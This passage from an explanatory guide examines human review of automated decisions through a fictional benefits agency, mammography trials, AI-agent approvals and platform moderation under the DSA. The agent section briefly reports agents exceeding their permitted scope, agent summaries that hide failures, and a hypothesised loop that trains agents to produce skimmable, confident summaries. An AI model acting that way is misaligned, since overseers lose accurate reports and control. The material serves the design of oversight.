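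A forced pause, which stops the reviewer from approving until a set period has passed, takes up less staff time. A one-minute pause on each suspension would take just over eight hours a month. It would prevent instant approval, but the caseworker might not use the minute to review the case. In the pathology experiment, time pressure made errors larger but did not make wrong switches more common, so relieving it might not reduce the number of wrong approvals.

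General training in AI is not enough. All 44 doctors in the Pakistani trial had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output, and wrong recommendations still lowered their scores. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped. Training reviewers on the known errors of the system they use may be more useful. The benefits agency could show caseworkers past suspensions caused by an extra payday. It could also tell them later which of their decisions were wrong, feedback that participants in the Joint Research Centre's study said they lacked.

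### A second reviewer

A second reviewer may catch errors the first one missed, but she may also overturn more correct outputs. The result depends on what happens when the two disagree. The figures below are invented and use the model that is wrong in 2 per cent of 10,000 claims. They assume that each reviewer catches half of the model's errors and wrongly overturns 5 per cent of its correct outputs, and that the reviewers' mistakes are independent.

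| Rule | Model's errors missed | Correct outputs overturned | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| One reviewer | 100 | 490 | 590 |
| Two reviewers, either can override | 50 | 956 | 1,006 |
| Two reviewers, both must agree to override | 150 | 25 | 175 |

If either reviewer can override the model, they catch more of its errors but make many more of their own. If both must agree to override, they catch only a quarter of the model's errors, but this is the only rule in the table that does better than no review. The AI Act instead lets either reviewer block a biometric match, which makes sense if acting on a wrong match is much worse than missing a correct one.

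As with biometric matches, the second reviewer should not see the first one's answer. Gaube's experiment with labelled advice suggests that she might follow it even though it came from a person. Double reading is common in breast screening, and Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, had radiologists do it with and without AI. They designed the experiment to study the effects of AI and of an unusually high share of cancers, not to measure what a second person adds. A second reviewer also roughly doubles the staff time needed, and the agency might instead use the extra time to let one caseworker make her calls.

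### Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green, who said oversight policies let agencies "shirk accountability", argued more broadly in 2022 that people generally cannot perform the oversight these policies expect of them. The policies still make flawed algorithms seem safe enough to use, because lawmakers and the public assume somebody will catch the errors. An agency can then adopt a system that would have been unacceptable without a reviewer, even though the reviewer changes little.

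Green proposed shifting the burden of proof to institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public could then examine the case, and the agency would need democratic approval. A policy brief from the German economic research institute ZEW (2023) similarly recommends against relying on human oversight if tests show that it fails to prevent harm or makes the harm worse.

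Green's argument implies that if a system is acceptable only because somebody reviews it, an agency loses its justification for using the system when the review fails. An agency could draw the opposite conclusion from this advice, and remove the caseworkers and let the model suspend claims by itself because review doesn't help.

One reply is that review also serves dignity and accountability, which can be reasons to keep it even if it fails a test of accuracy. But these aims don't justify using a bad model or approving files unread. If nobody reads the file, the cleaner gets no hearing and nobody understands the decision. Green's demand for evidence can accommodate these aims if the agency must state the purpose of its review. If the purpose is a hearing, the agency should show that claimants get one.

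Another objection is that imperfect oversight may still be better than having people decide without AI. In the experiments Vaccaro and colleagues analysed, people with AI usually did better than people alone. If the benefits agency abandoned its model, caseworkers would have to decide all 10,000 claims unaided and might make more mistakes. The agency should therefore test the model with human review against both unaided caseworkers and the model alone. Green is right, though, that it should do so before anyone loses a payment.

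### How an organisation can test its reviewers

The most direct test is to place known errors among ordinary cases. The agency could take old claims in which the original evidence shows that the claimant was entitled, attach a recommendation to suspend, and add them to the caseworkers' files. Caseworkers should know that tests take place, but not which files are tests. The agency also needs to prevent test files from triggering real letters or affecting real payments, so that no one loses money if a caseworker misses the error.

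The planted errors should resemble the model's real ones. If they all involve extra paydays, a good result is weak evidence that caseworkers also catch wages that an employer reported wrongly. The agency should also plant correct suspensions to measure how often caseworkers reject them.

A few test files give only a rough estimate of how often a caseworker catches errors. If she catches 14 of 20 planted errors, the best estimate of her catch rate is 70 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46 to 88 per cent. Each caseworker normally sees 100 suspensions a month, of which about six are wrong. Planting all 20 test files in one month would raise the share of errors to more than a fifth, which might make her unusually alert. Planting four a month for five months would keep the share below a tenth. It would also show whether she becomes less alert over time, and Spatola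 recommends testing people after repeated exposure to a system.

Time per case is easier to measure but proves less. A caseworker who approved a suspension after 30 seconds cannot have made a half-hour call to the employer, but one who had the file open for half an hour may have made the call or been doing something else. Times are more informative when the agency compares them across cases. Much faster approvals towards the end of a shift, for example, would suggest that reviewers are paying less attention.

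Comparing reviewers' decisions with and without the output shows how it affects their judgement. The agency could copy the pathology experiment by having caseworkers decide a set of old claims without the model's recommendation, then decide them again with it a few weeks later. Someone would also have to establish the right answers from the original evidence. The agency could then count how often caseworkers switched from a right decision to a wrong one after seeing the recommendation, and how often they switched from wrong to right. Some decisions would change anyway on a second reading, so a second group should decide the claims twice without seeing the recommendation.

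The agency should choose a pass mark before it sees the results. Suppose 6 per cent of the recommended suspensions are wrong and caseworkers wrongly reject 2 per cent of the sound ones. By the override formula, caseworkers must catch more than 31 per cent of the wrong suspensions for review to reduce the total number of errors. The agency may reasonably demand a much higher catch rate, since every wrong suspension they miss leaves an entitled person without money.

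## Choosing which cases a person reviews

If checking a claim with an employer takes half an hour, a caseworker can check about 14 claims in a seven-hour day. The fictional agency's five caseworkers can therefore properly check about 1,400 of its 10,000 monthly claims. If the agency doesn't choose which ones, the caseworkers will, perhaps by skimming everything or by starting at the top of the list and stopping when the day ends.

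### Reviewing the claims the model is unsure about

Under a *confidence threshold*, the model estimates how likely each of its outputs is to be right. Outputs with an estimate below a set figure, such as 90 per cent, go to a person, and the rest take effect without review. This rule is a simple form of *deferral*, in which the system passes a case to a person instead of deciding it.

Take the weaker model from the override example, which is wrong in 1,000 of 10,000 claims. Caseworkers catch half of the errors they see and wrongly overturn 5 per cent of correct outputs, so reviewing every claim leaves 950 errors. Now suppose the agency sends them only the 2,000 claims on which the model is least confident, and these contain 700 of the 1,000 errors. The caseworkers miss 350 of those errors and wrongly overturn 65 of the 1,300 correct outputs. The 8,000 claims that nobody reviews contain another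 300 errors, so the total is:

350 + 65 + 300 = 715

Reviewing a fifth of the claims leaves 235 fewer errors than reviewing them all. In the other 8,000 claims, the caseworkers would have corrected 150 errors but changed 385 correct outputs to wrong ones.

The result is much worse if the 2,000 claims contain only 200 of the errors. The caseworkers then miss 100 of those, introduce 90 new ones and never see the other 800, which leaves 990 errors. The agency would do equally well on average by drawing 2,000 claims at random, since a fifth of the claims would contain about a fifth of the errors.

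| Claims reviewed | Hours at 30 minutes each | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,000 |
| All 10,000 | 5,000 | 950 |
| 2,000, containing 700 errors | 1,000 | 715 |
| 2,000, containing 200 errors | 1,000 | 990 |

Full review takes 100 hours of work for each net error removed, while the better routing takes 3.5. But the better routing still requires 1,000 hours a month, and five caseworkers have only 700, so the agency would have to hire more caseworkers or lower the threshold so that fewer claims are sent to them.

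These figures are based on the assumption that caseworkers review doubtful claims as accurately as ordinary ones. They may be less accurate on doubtful claims, because a payslip that a model can't read may be illegible to a person too, or more accurate, because they have time to telephone the employer.

### When the model is confidently wrong

*Calibration* is how closely a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model is 90 per cent confident, it is right nine times out of ten. Suppose a person reviews only claims on which the model is less than 90 per cent confident. If the model is 95 per cent confident about claims on which it is right only 85 per cent of the time, all of them will go through without review.

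An agency can correct this kind of overconfidence fairly easily if it affects all claims alike. It could adjust the confidence figures, or use them only to rank the claims and send the 2,000 lowest for human review. The second method works as long as the model ranks the claims correctly.

A model that is well calibrated on average but overconfident about a particular group is harder to deal with. Suppose the model is 95 per cent confident about each of 1,000 claims and wrong about 50 of them, as its confidence implies. All 50 errors could fall among 60 people who are paid every four weeks, and the cleaner could easily be one of them. Two full wages in one month look like strong evidence of undeclared income, so the model may be very confident that the agency should suspend her claim, in which case no caseworker would open her file.

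To find such a group, the agency has to re-examine a random sample of claims at each confidence level and compare accuracy for people with different pay patterns, which it will do only if someone suspects that pay patterns matter.

### Learned deferral

A confidence threshold takes no account of whether a person would do better than the model. *Learned deferral* does, by estimating both from past cases. It passes a case to a person if:

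*M* > *P* + *c*

Here *M* is the model's expected loss, which is its chance of being wrong multiplied by the harm from a wrong decision. *P* is the person's expected loss on the same case, and *c* is the cost of the review. In this invented example, a wrong decision does £300 of harm and a review costs £15.

| Claim | Model's chance of error | Caseworker's chance of error | *M* | *P* + *c* | Who decides |
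|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer can confirm the wages | 8% | 1% | £24 | £18 | Caseworker |
| Employer has closed and left no records | 30% | 28% | £90 | £99 | Model |
| Ordinary monthly salary | 2% | 1% | £6 | £18 | Model |

A 90 per cent confidence threshold would instead leave the first claim to the model, although a phone call could settle it, and send the second to a caseworker who could add very little.

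The results depend heavily on the harm figure. If a wrong decision did £3,000 of harm, the ordinary salary claim would also go to a caseworker, because *M* (£60) would exceed *P* + *c* (£45). Somebody with authority over policy has to set this figure, as with the relative harm of wrong suspensions and wrong payments.

To estimate *P*, the agency needs past claims for which it knows both the caseworker's decision and the correct one, but it seldom knows the correct one. The estimate also becomes outdated as experienced caseworkers leave. Once the system stops sending caseworkers ordinary claims, the agency gets no new data on how well they handle such claims, and the caseworkers get out of practice, as Bainbridge warned. Sending them a few ordinary claims at random would help with both problems.

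The second claim in the table also shows a limit of the rule. The rule leaves this claim to the model, which has a 30 per cent chance of getting it wrong, because a caseworker would hardly do better. This minimises the expected loss if the only choice is between the model and the caseworker. But the agency could also keep paying while it looks for other evidence. And if review is meant to give the claimant a hearing, the fact that a caseworker is only slightly more accurate is not a reason to skip it.

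### Random audits and compulsory review

A routing rule doesn't show which errors it lets through, so the agency also needs to audit a random sample of the claims that nobody reviewed. In the example, those 8,000 claims contained either 300 errors or 800. An auditor who carefully re-examined 200 of them and caught every error in that sample would expect to find seven or eight in the first case and 20 in the second. The audit would take 100 hours and correct very few claims, but it would give the agency a good idea of whether its routing works.

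The agency could also require a caseworker to review every suspension, including the cleaner's, regardless of the model's confidence. If 30 of the 500 suspensions are wrong, caseworkers with the same catch rate would correct 15 of them and wrongly cancel about 24 sound ones. Total errors would rise slightly, but 15 people would keep money they are entitled to. This review would not correct the other 970 errors, which are wrong payments.

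These designs can be combined. Reviewing every suspension takes 250 hours and the audit takes 100, which leaves the five caseworkers 350 hours for the 700 most doubtful payments. This seems a better use of their time than any one of the designs alone, because a person decides every suspension, however confident the model is, and the audit shows what the threshold misses.

### The Swedish mammography trial

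MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden's breast screening programme, tested using AI to decide how many radiologists read each mammogram. Two radiologists normally read each one. In the trial's AI group, software scored each scan for risk, then sent low- and intermediate-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes. The software also helped the radiologists detect suspicious findings. About 90 per cent of the scans went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

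In January 2026, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They analysed 105,915 women, about half in each group. Their main measure was the rate of interval cancers, cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years of the last one. This rate should have risen if the software had sent many hard-to-see cancers to a single radiologist who then missed them.

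| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers detected at screening per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The detection rates come from *Augmentation or erosion?* and the numbers of readings from ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half*.

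The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. The rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the other group, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true rate could be somewhat higher with AI. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20 per cent, and the upper end of the interval falls just within that margin. The evidence for higher sensitivity is stronger.

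Because the AI group had both the routing and the help with detection, the trial cannot separate their effects. Radiologists may have found more cancers mainly because the software pointed to them. The trial also did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused harm), so it is unclear how much the extra detections benefited the women.

A radiologist still read every scan, and Gommers told ScienceBlog that the study does not support replacing staff with AI. The benefits agency could copy the design by having one caseworker check every suspension and a second check only the riskiest, but the trial is not evidence for leaving 8,000 claims unread. The agency would also have no equivalent of interval cancers for detecting wrong payments. A missed cancer usually produces symptoms eventually, but people who receive too much money may never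 report it.

### Unread scans and AI as a second reader

OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes another trial, a paired study of 31,301 women that compared standard reading with an AI strategy that excluded low-risk scans from human reading. Radiologists read only about a third of the scans under the AI strategy, according to Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*.

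The strategy raised cancer detection from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women and cut the radiologists' workload by 63.6 per cent. But it increased the share of women called back for further tests by 14.8 per cent, which, according to the abstract on cancer.fr, failed the trial's test for being no worse than standard reading. Most of the extra detections and recalls came from ordinary digital mammography. Both rates remained stable with digital breast tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image.

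AI can also act as a second reader. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in ScreenTrustCAD, another prospective trial, replacing one of two radiologists with AI did not worsen cancer detection by more than the accepted margin. In a Scottish study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, De Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) kept both radiologists and added AI as a further check. They ran the software on scans from 10,889 women and showed its result to the radiologists only when it recommended recalling a woman the radiologists had not recalled.

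The AI recommended another look in 1,345 cases, but only after radiologists had reached their own decision, so it could not influence their first reading. After these extra reviews, radiologists recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers, or one for every 122 reviews. Sixty-three per cent of the reviews took no more than 30 seconds. Radiologists most often rejected the AI's recommendation because comparison with earlier mammograms showed no notable change.

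De Vries and colleagues also used the data to simulate other designs. In the main simulation, AI replaced the second reader when it agreed with the first that a woman did not need recalling, and the extra check remained in place. This would have found 10.4 per cent more cancers than routine reading and reduced the number of human readings by up to 31 per cent. Another design would have cut readings by 44 per cent but missed one cancer that routine reading had found. These are simulations, so they cannot show whether radiologists would read differently if they knew AI was the second reader.

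The study also shows why routing needs a default for cases the system never scores. A software fault prevented 4,992 women's scans from reaching the AI, and the AI did not read another 1,260 because it could not handle those types of scan. Radiologists still read all these women's scans in the usual way. If the agency reviewed only the claims that its model flagged, a claim that never reached the model could go through unchecked.

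A second AI is useful only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If the agency bought another model and connected it to the same payroll feed, both models would probably show that the cleaner had earned twice her usual wage.

### Approving the actions of an AI agent

An *AI agent* carries out a task through a series of actions, such as searching files, sending messages and changing records. People overseeing an agent therefore have to choose which actions to review as well as which cases. The ICO's definition, quoted in National Law Review's *UK regulator launches call for evidence on agentic AI* (2026), covers systems based on a large language model that have tools, memory and some autonomy in using them.

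Suppose the benefits agency gives an AI agent the 500 claims flagged for suspension. For each claim, the agent opens the payroll record, emails the employer, corrects the income figure, drafts a letter and, if necessary, stops the payment. If each claim takes 20 actions and the agent asks permission for every one, the caseworkers get 10,000 approval prompts a month, or 100 per caseworker per day.

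People who keep approving prompts are likely to stop paying close attention to them, which Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) call "approval fatigue" in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. The person approving often also wants the task finished, so she has a reason to click "yes". Experienced programmers take shortcuts too, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan describes.

Mitchell and colleagues draw on research into older kinds of automation and on users' own accounts, and give no figures for how often people approve, interrupt or switch off prompts. Such figures would be as ambiguous as override rates, because a caseworker who approves 95 per cent of requests may be checking a good agent carefully or clicking from habit. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching whether she spends less time on each approval while her approval rate stays the same, and whether she stops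 asking for more information when the stakes rise. They warn that this monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to judge performance.

A caseworker may reasonably switch off the approval prompts if she prefers to watch the agent work and interrupt it when something looks wrong. But this moves her from in the loop, where the agent waits for her approval, to on the loop, where it continues even if she looks away.

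*Permission scopes* limit what an agent can access and do, and they work even when nobody is paying attention. The agency could let its agent read payroll records and draft letters but give it no way to stop a payment. Baum and Laux think limits set in advance may remain workable when agents act too fast, or on too large a scale, for people to correct them as they go.

These limits are difficult to set well. According to the ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks*, the more independent an agent is and the less predictable its surroundings, the harder it is to specify fully what the user wants. An agent can also do harm while staying within its permissions. For example, an agent allowed to email employers could email the wrong one and reveal that the cleaner claims benefits.

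### Which actions need approval

The agency could require approval according to how much is at stake and whether it can undo the action.

| Action | Can the agency undo it? | Stake for the claimant | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a payroll record | No, but it changes nothing | Low | Permission scope and log |
| Draft a letter | Yes | Low until someone sends it | Review with the rest of the file |
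| Change the income figure | Yes, if the system keeps the old one | High if it affects payment | Review before it affects payment |
| Email an employer | No | Loss of privacy | Approval first |
| Stop a payment | Only partly: it can pay arrears but not prevent missed rent | High | Approval first |

If each claim needs two approvals, one for the email and one for stopping the payment, each caseworker gets ten prompts a day instead of 100. She can review the other changes together in what Mitchell and colleagues call "batch review", where the agent completes a logical unit of work and then shows all its changes at once. This may also help her find errors she would miss when approving each step separately. For example, the two March paydays are easier to notice when both payslips and the new income figure are on one screen.

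An action that seems harmless can still determine the result. If the agent retrieves the March payslips but not February's, the caseworker who approves the suspension may never see that the cleaner is paid every four weeks. According to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026), the ICO expects organisations to consider the whole workflow when they assess whether human involvement is meaningful. Human input at one point in a chain of machine decisions may not be enough.

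Logs let a reviewer reconstruct such a chain. They should record each action, the data the agent used and any approval it received. The reviewer also needs the raw log, because an agent's own summary can be wrong or hide a failure. Mitchell and colleagues recommend comparing the two. Later review suits actions that the agency can still undo, but not ones like sending an email.

Careless approvals may also make future agents harder to oversee. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which developers treat approval as a sign of success and train agents on it. Tired users tend to approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, so the agents learn to produce more of them. The hypothesis is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues offer no direct evidence that this has happened.

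Mitchell and colleagues distinguish adapting to agents from adapting to search engines. A search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent requires her to authorise actions in a plan that is already under way. People could still learn which of an agent's prompts deserve attention, but they would learn much faster if agents showed them only those prompts.

### The ICO's call for evidence on agents

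On 8 October 2026, the ICO opened a call for evidence on how data protection law applies to AI agents, with 45 questions on six themes. According to TLT's *The ICO's Agentic AI Call For Evidence* (2026), these include how organisations keep personal data secure, how they divide responsibility when several contribute to one agent, and whether an agent may reuse what it learned in one task for another. The ICO also confirmed that it had made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute after reports that some agents had exceeded their permitted scope.

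According to Legal 500's report on the call, the ICO currently expects organisations to choose an agent's level of autonomy deliberately, with permissions and approval thresholds that match the risk to personal data. The ICO also suggests registering each agent to an owner, with a defined purpose and permissions. At the benefits agency, the caseworker who notices the payday error could then report it to the agent's owner.

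The ICO suggests that, for transparency, agents may need to give people further notices and ask for approval as a task proceeds, even if this adds "friction". Approval fatigue could get worse if organisations respond by adding a prompt to every step. An organisation can tell a claimant what the agent has done without asking a caseworker to approve it, so the guidance should treat notices and approval requests separately.

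The call closed on 20 November, and the ICO plans to publish guidance in spring 2027 (Malcolm, 2026, *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*). Until then, it advises people who use agents to check which actions need their approval and whether a permission covers one task or continues afterwards. It also reminds them that they can start with the most limited mode. Developers could spare users some of this work by making that mode the default.

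## Moderation tools and the people behind them

Social media platforms use confidence thresholds on a far larger scale than a benefits agency does. They do so with *moderation tools*, software that detects, blocks, labels or queues content. Platforms apply these tools to users' posts, and an organisation that runs an AI chatbot can apply them to what people type and what the chatbot answers. Users and communities can also set their own filters, for example to hide every post that contains a certain word.

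### One post, from score to complaint

Suppose the cleaner, after losing her benefit, posts on a large platform: "I could murder whoever designed this form." A *classifier*, a model that sorts items into categories, gives the post a score of 0.92 for threats of violence. The platform removes posts automatically from 0.95 upwards and sends those between 0.80 and 0.95 to a moderator, so hers joins a queue. (The post and the scores are invented.)

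Her place in the queue may depend on more than the score. According to *Platforms on the hook?* (Vargas Penagos, 2025), Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, prioritizes content that is severe, spreading quickly, or likely to break its rules or cause harm offline. A joke that only a dozen people have read could wait a long time. The platform also has to decide whether to leave the post visible in the meantime.

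If the moderator removes the post, the platform tells the cleaner why, and she can complain. Meta also uses the moderator's decision as a label when it retrains its classifier. If the moderator mistakes the joke for a threat and nobody corrects the mistake, the classifier may give the next similar joke a higher score. Complaints can also show that moderators interpret a rule differently, in which case the platform needs to rewrite it.

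Users may also report posts, either directly to a moderator or to software that assesses the report. Vargas Penagos also describes a proposal called "conditional delegation", in which people first work with the model to identify cases it handles reliably, such as posts containing a particular word. The model then decides only those cases.

Having more people review a post does not always produce agreement. In May 2023, a Pakistani politician told parliament that public officials, including himself, should be hanged. Meta's automated systems flagged a news video of the speech 45 times. One human reviewer found that the video broke the rules on incitement, and another found that it did not. Policy specialists then decided to leave the video up, and Meta's Oversight Board, a semi-external panel of experts, agreed. The Board selects the cases it hears, so most disputed posts never get this much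 review.

### Rare violations and wrong removals

When few posts break the rules, even a good classifier can make more wrong removals than right ones. Suppose 1 per cent of 1,000,000 posts break the rules. A classifier catches 90 per cent of the violations and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other posts, and the platform removes everything it flags:

- Of the 10,000 posts that break the rules, the platform removes 9,000.
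- Of the 990,000 posts that do not, it removes 9,900.

The platform therefore removes 18,900 posts, 52 per cent of them wrongly. Harmless posts outnumber violations by 99 to one, so even a small error rate among them leads to many wrongful removals. If only 0.1 per cent of posts broke the rules, 92 per cent of the same classifier's removals would be wrong.

The classifier is right about 98.9 per cent of all posts, but this figure, its *accuracy*, is a poor measure of how well it works, because a classifier that flagged nothing would be right about 99 per cent of them. *Precision* and *recall* are more useful. Precision is the share of flagged posts that break the rules, here 48 per cent. Recall is the share of violations that the classifier flags, here 90 per cent.

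The platform could raise the threshold so that the classifier catches, say, 70 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of other posts. It could also have moderators read the 10,910 posts that score between the old threshold and the new one, of which 2,000 break the rules. The last row of the table assumes that moderators correctly judge nine in ten of those 2,000 violations and nine in ten of the other posts they read.

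| Rule | Violations removed | Harmless posts removed | Violations left up | Posts a person reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 9,000 | 9,900 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Higher threshold | 7,000 | 990 | 3,000 | 0 |
| Higher threshold, moderators read borderline posts | 8,800 | 1,881 | 1,200 | 10,910 |

Compared with the original threshold, the queue prevents about 8,000 wrong removals and leaves up only 200 more violations. Reviewing it takes 182 hours at a minute per post. The result depends on the moderators' accuracy, and borderline posts are often hard to judge, as Meta's two reviewers found. If moderators judged only seven in ten posts correctly, they would remove 1,400 more violations than the higher threshold alone, but also 2,673 more harmless posts.

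Error rates also change over time. A classifier does worse on posts that differ from its training data, such as posts that use new slang. Vargas Penagos cites a European Commission assessment that found wrong removals and appeals increased during the COVID-19 pandemic, when platforms had fewer moderators and relied more on automation.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) allows platforms to remove posts automatically. Vargas Penagos argues that moderation falls under Article 22 of the GDPR because removing a post or closing an account affects the user's contract with the platform. He also argues that the DSA provides the legal authorisation Article 22 requires. He thinks a right to human review of every decision would defeat the purpose of automating moderation. The AI Act's human oversight duty does not cover moderation, because moderation is not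 on the Act's high-risk list. The DSA's main requirement for human involvement applies only after someone complains.

Article 17 of the DSA, in the text published by the Council of the EU, requires platforms to give a statement of reasons when they restrict content or an account. Restrictions include removing a post, demoting it or stopping payments for it. The statement must give the facts, the rule and why the content breaks it, say whether software detected the content or helped to decide, and explain how to contest the decision. A message saying only that a user had "violated community standards" would not be enough. Platforms do not have to send statements about deceptive bulk advertising.

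Under Article 20, users have at least six months to complain free of charge. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up. The platform must decide complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff", and not solely by automated means. The better reading is that a person has to consider each complaint, since a nominal reviewer adds nothing to the first decision. "Supervision" is a weak enough word that a platform might argue software can draft every reply while a manager looks over the totals, but the ban on deciding solely by automated means would then achieve very little.

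Article 21 lets users take a dispute to an independent certified body, even if they have not complained to the platform first. The platform must engage in good faith, and it pays the body's fees if the user wins. A user who loses does not pay the platform's costs unless she clearly acted in bad faith. But the body cannot impose a binding settlement, so a user who needs an enforceable order must still go to court. Small companies are generally exempt from Articles 20 and 21, but not from the duty to give reasons.

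If users can't explain what went wrong when they appeal, a second moderator has little more information than the first. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram users could not give reasons or evidence when they appealed, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*. On 30 November 2026, the Commission made a set of commitments by Meta binding. Meta has four months to add a text box to appeals and let users attach up to three files. It will also cut the number of clicks needed to reach its tool for reporting illegal content from between 11 and 20 to two. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* ("Meta makes superficial improvements"), points out that unjustified account suspensions remain a problem.

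### How much moderation is automated

Platforms send their statements of reasons to a public database and also publish summary reports. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the two for eight large platforms over the second half of 2025. The database held 630 million statements from these platforms for that period.

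TikTok processed 91 per cent of its statements by fully automated means. Facebook and Instagram classified none of theirs as fully automated, although their own reports describe extensive automated moderation. X marked almost all of its decisions as involving no automation, yet reported taking them on the day the content appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible. The number of decisions is also uncertain. YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions on its own initiative against user content under its terms, but the database contains only 170,000.

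The audit suggests that it is too early to compare the volume of decisions across platforms, although the European Commission says that a common reporting format, introduced for this period, makes this easy. Platforms seem to disagree about what counts as partly or fully automated, so TikTok may simply be classifying its decisions more candidly than Facebook. The automated share also doesn't show whether moderators examined the remaining decisions properly or just accepted the software's suggestions.

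Platforms also report how well their classifiers perform:

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| YouTube (user content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

YouTube's reported accuracy matches the example classifier's, but its recall implies that it misses nearly every violation. That recall is so low that YouTube may be measuring something unusual. Facebook reported taking roughly 172 million actions on its own initiative under its terms, and even at its high reported precision, nearly 7 million of them would be wrong if that precision applied to them all.

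These are the platforms' own figures, and they depend on who decides what counts as a violation. An overall figure can also hide poor performance in a less common language. Only Facebook and Instagram reported results for all 24 official EU languages.

### What reversal rates leave out

Since the DSA took effect, users have appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' internal systems, and platforms have reversed 30 per cent of them, or nearly 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). This 30 per cent is not an error rate for all moderation decisions, because users choose which ones to appeal.

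In the example with 18,900 removals, suppose 10 per cent of the users whose harmless posts were removed complain, as do 2 per cent of those whose posts broke the rules. The platform receives 990 justified complaints and 180 unjustified ones. If it decides them all correctly, it reverses 85 per cent of the removals that users complained about, although only 52 per cent of all its removals were wrong. The other 8,910 harmless posts stay down. A platform could also lower its reversal rate by rejecting more justified complaints.

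The success rate also depends on which appeals a platform counts. Tumblr received 153 appeals from people who had reported content, according to Automattic's *Appeals by Reporters*. Tumblr approved one, rejected eight and classified 144 as invalid. The success rate is less than 1 per cent of all appeals, but 11 per cent of the nine it decided.

An independent body can review moderation decisions so that platforms don't judge themselves, but only if it can see the content. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers more than 10,200 decisions that the Centre, one of the certified bodies, made between April 2025 and March 2026. When the Centre reviewed the content, it disagreed with the platform 59 per cent of the time. In 72 per cent of its decisions, however, the platform had not supplied the content, so the Centre found for the user by default. Users won 88 per cent of all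 decisions, including these defaults.

A default decision may be worth very little because nobody has judged the content, the decision does not bind the platform, and the Centre still lacks consistent information about whether platforms comply. Account suspensions were the worst affected. The Centre received the content in fewer than 150 of more than 5,000 eligible disputes about them. Platforms sometimes said they could not find it, or sent only the text of the user's profile.

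In the cases it did review, the Centre overturned 52 per cent of decisions to remove content and 63 per cent of decisions to leave it up. Users chose to bring these disputes, so the rates do not apply to moderation generally, but they suggest that changing a threshold would not be enough, because it reduces one kind of error while increasing the other. Even successful users can wait a long time. A Czech photographer complained in December 2025 that Facebook had removed an artistic nude, although it was blurred in line with Meta's rules. Meta restored it in March 2026.

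### Filters on what an AI system produces

An organisation that offers a chatbot can use an input filter to check what someone types before it reaches the model, and an output filter to check the answer before the user sees it. The output filter may let an answer through, delete part of it, replace it with a standard message or hold it for a person to review. This gives the organisation some control over a model that another company built and that it may not be able to retrain.

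Output filters have the same base-rate problem as platform moderation. Suppose the benefits agency's chatbot gives 20,000 answers a month, of which 20 are abusive or reveal another claimant's data. A filter with the same error rates as the classifier above would block 18 of those 20, along with about 200 acceptable answers. Wrongly blocked answers may affect the people who most need help. For example, if a claimant writes that she has left a violent partner and has no money, a filter for violent content might block a useful answer about refuges.

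At this volume, a caseworker can check every blocked answer. Checking 218 answers at two minutes each takes just over seven hours a month, and she could reply to the claimants herself. She would not see the two bad answers that the filter missed. A random sample of a few hundred answers would probably miss them too, so the agency should also give claimants an easy way to report a bad answer.

A filter that looks for abuse or personal data will not catch an ordinary mistake. If the chatbot tells the cleaner that she has two weeks to appeal when she has a month, the filter will let the answer through because it contains neither. Preventing this requires checking the answer against the agency's rules.

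The DSA fits these filters poorly. It defines moderation as dealing with information that users provide, so it probably gives a claimant no right to a statement of reasons when a filter blocks the chatbot's answer. Its database also shows little about how platforms treat AI-generated posts. Trujillo and colleagues found that TikTok never used the label "synthetic media", while X applied it to almost all of its statements.

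### Filters that users and communities set

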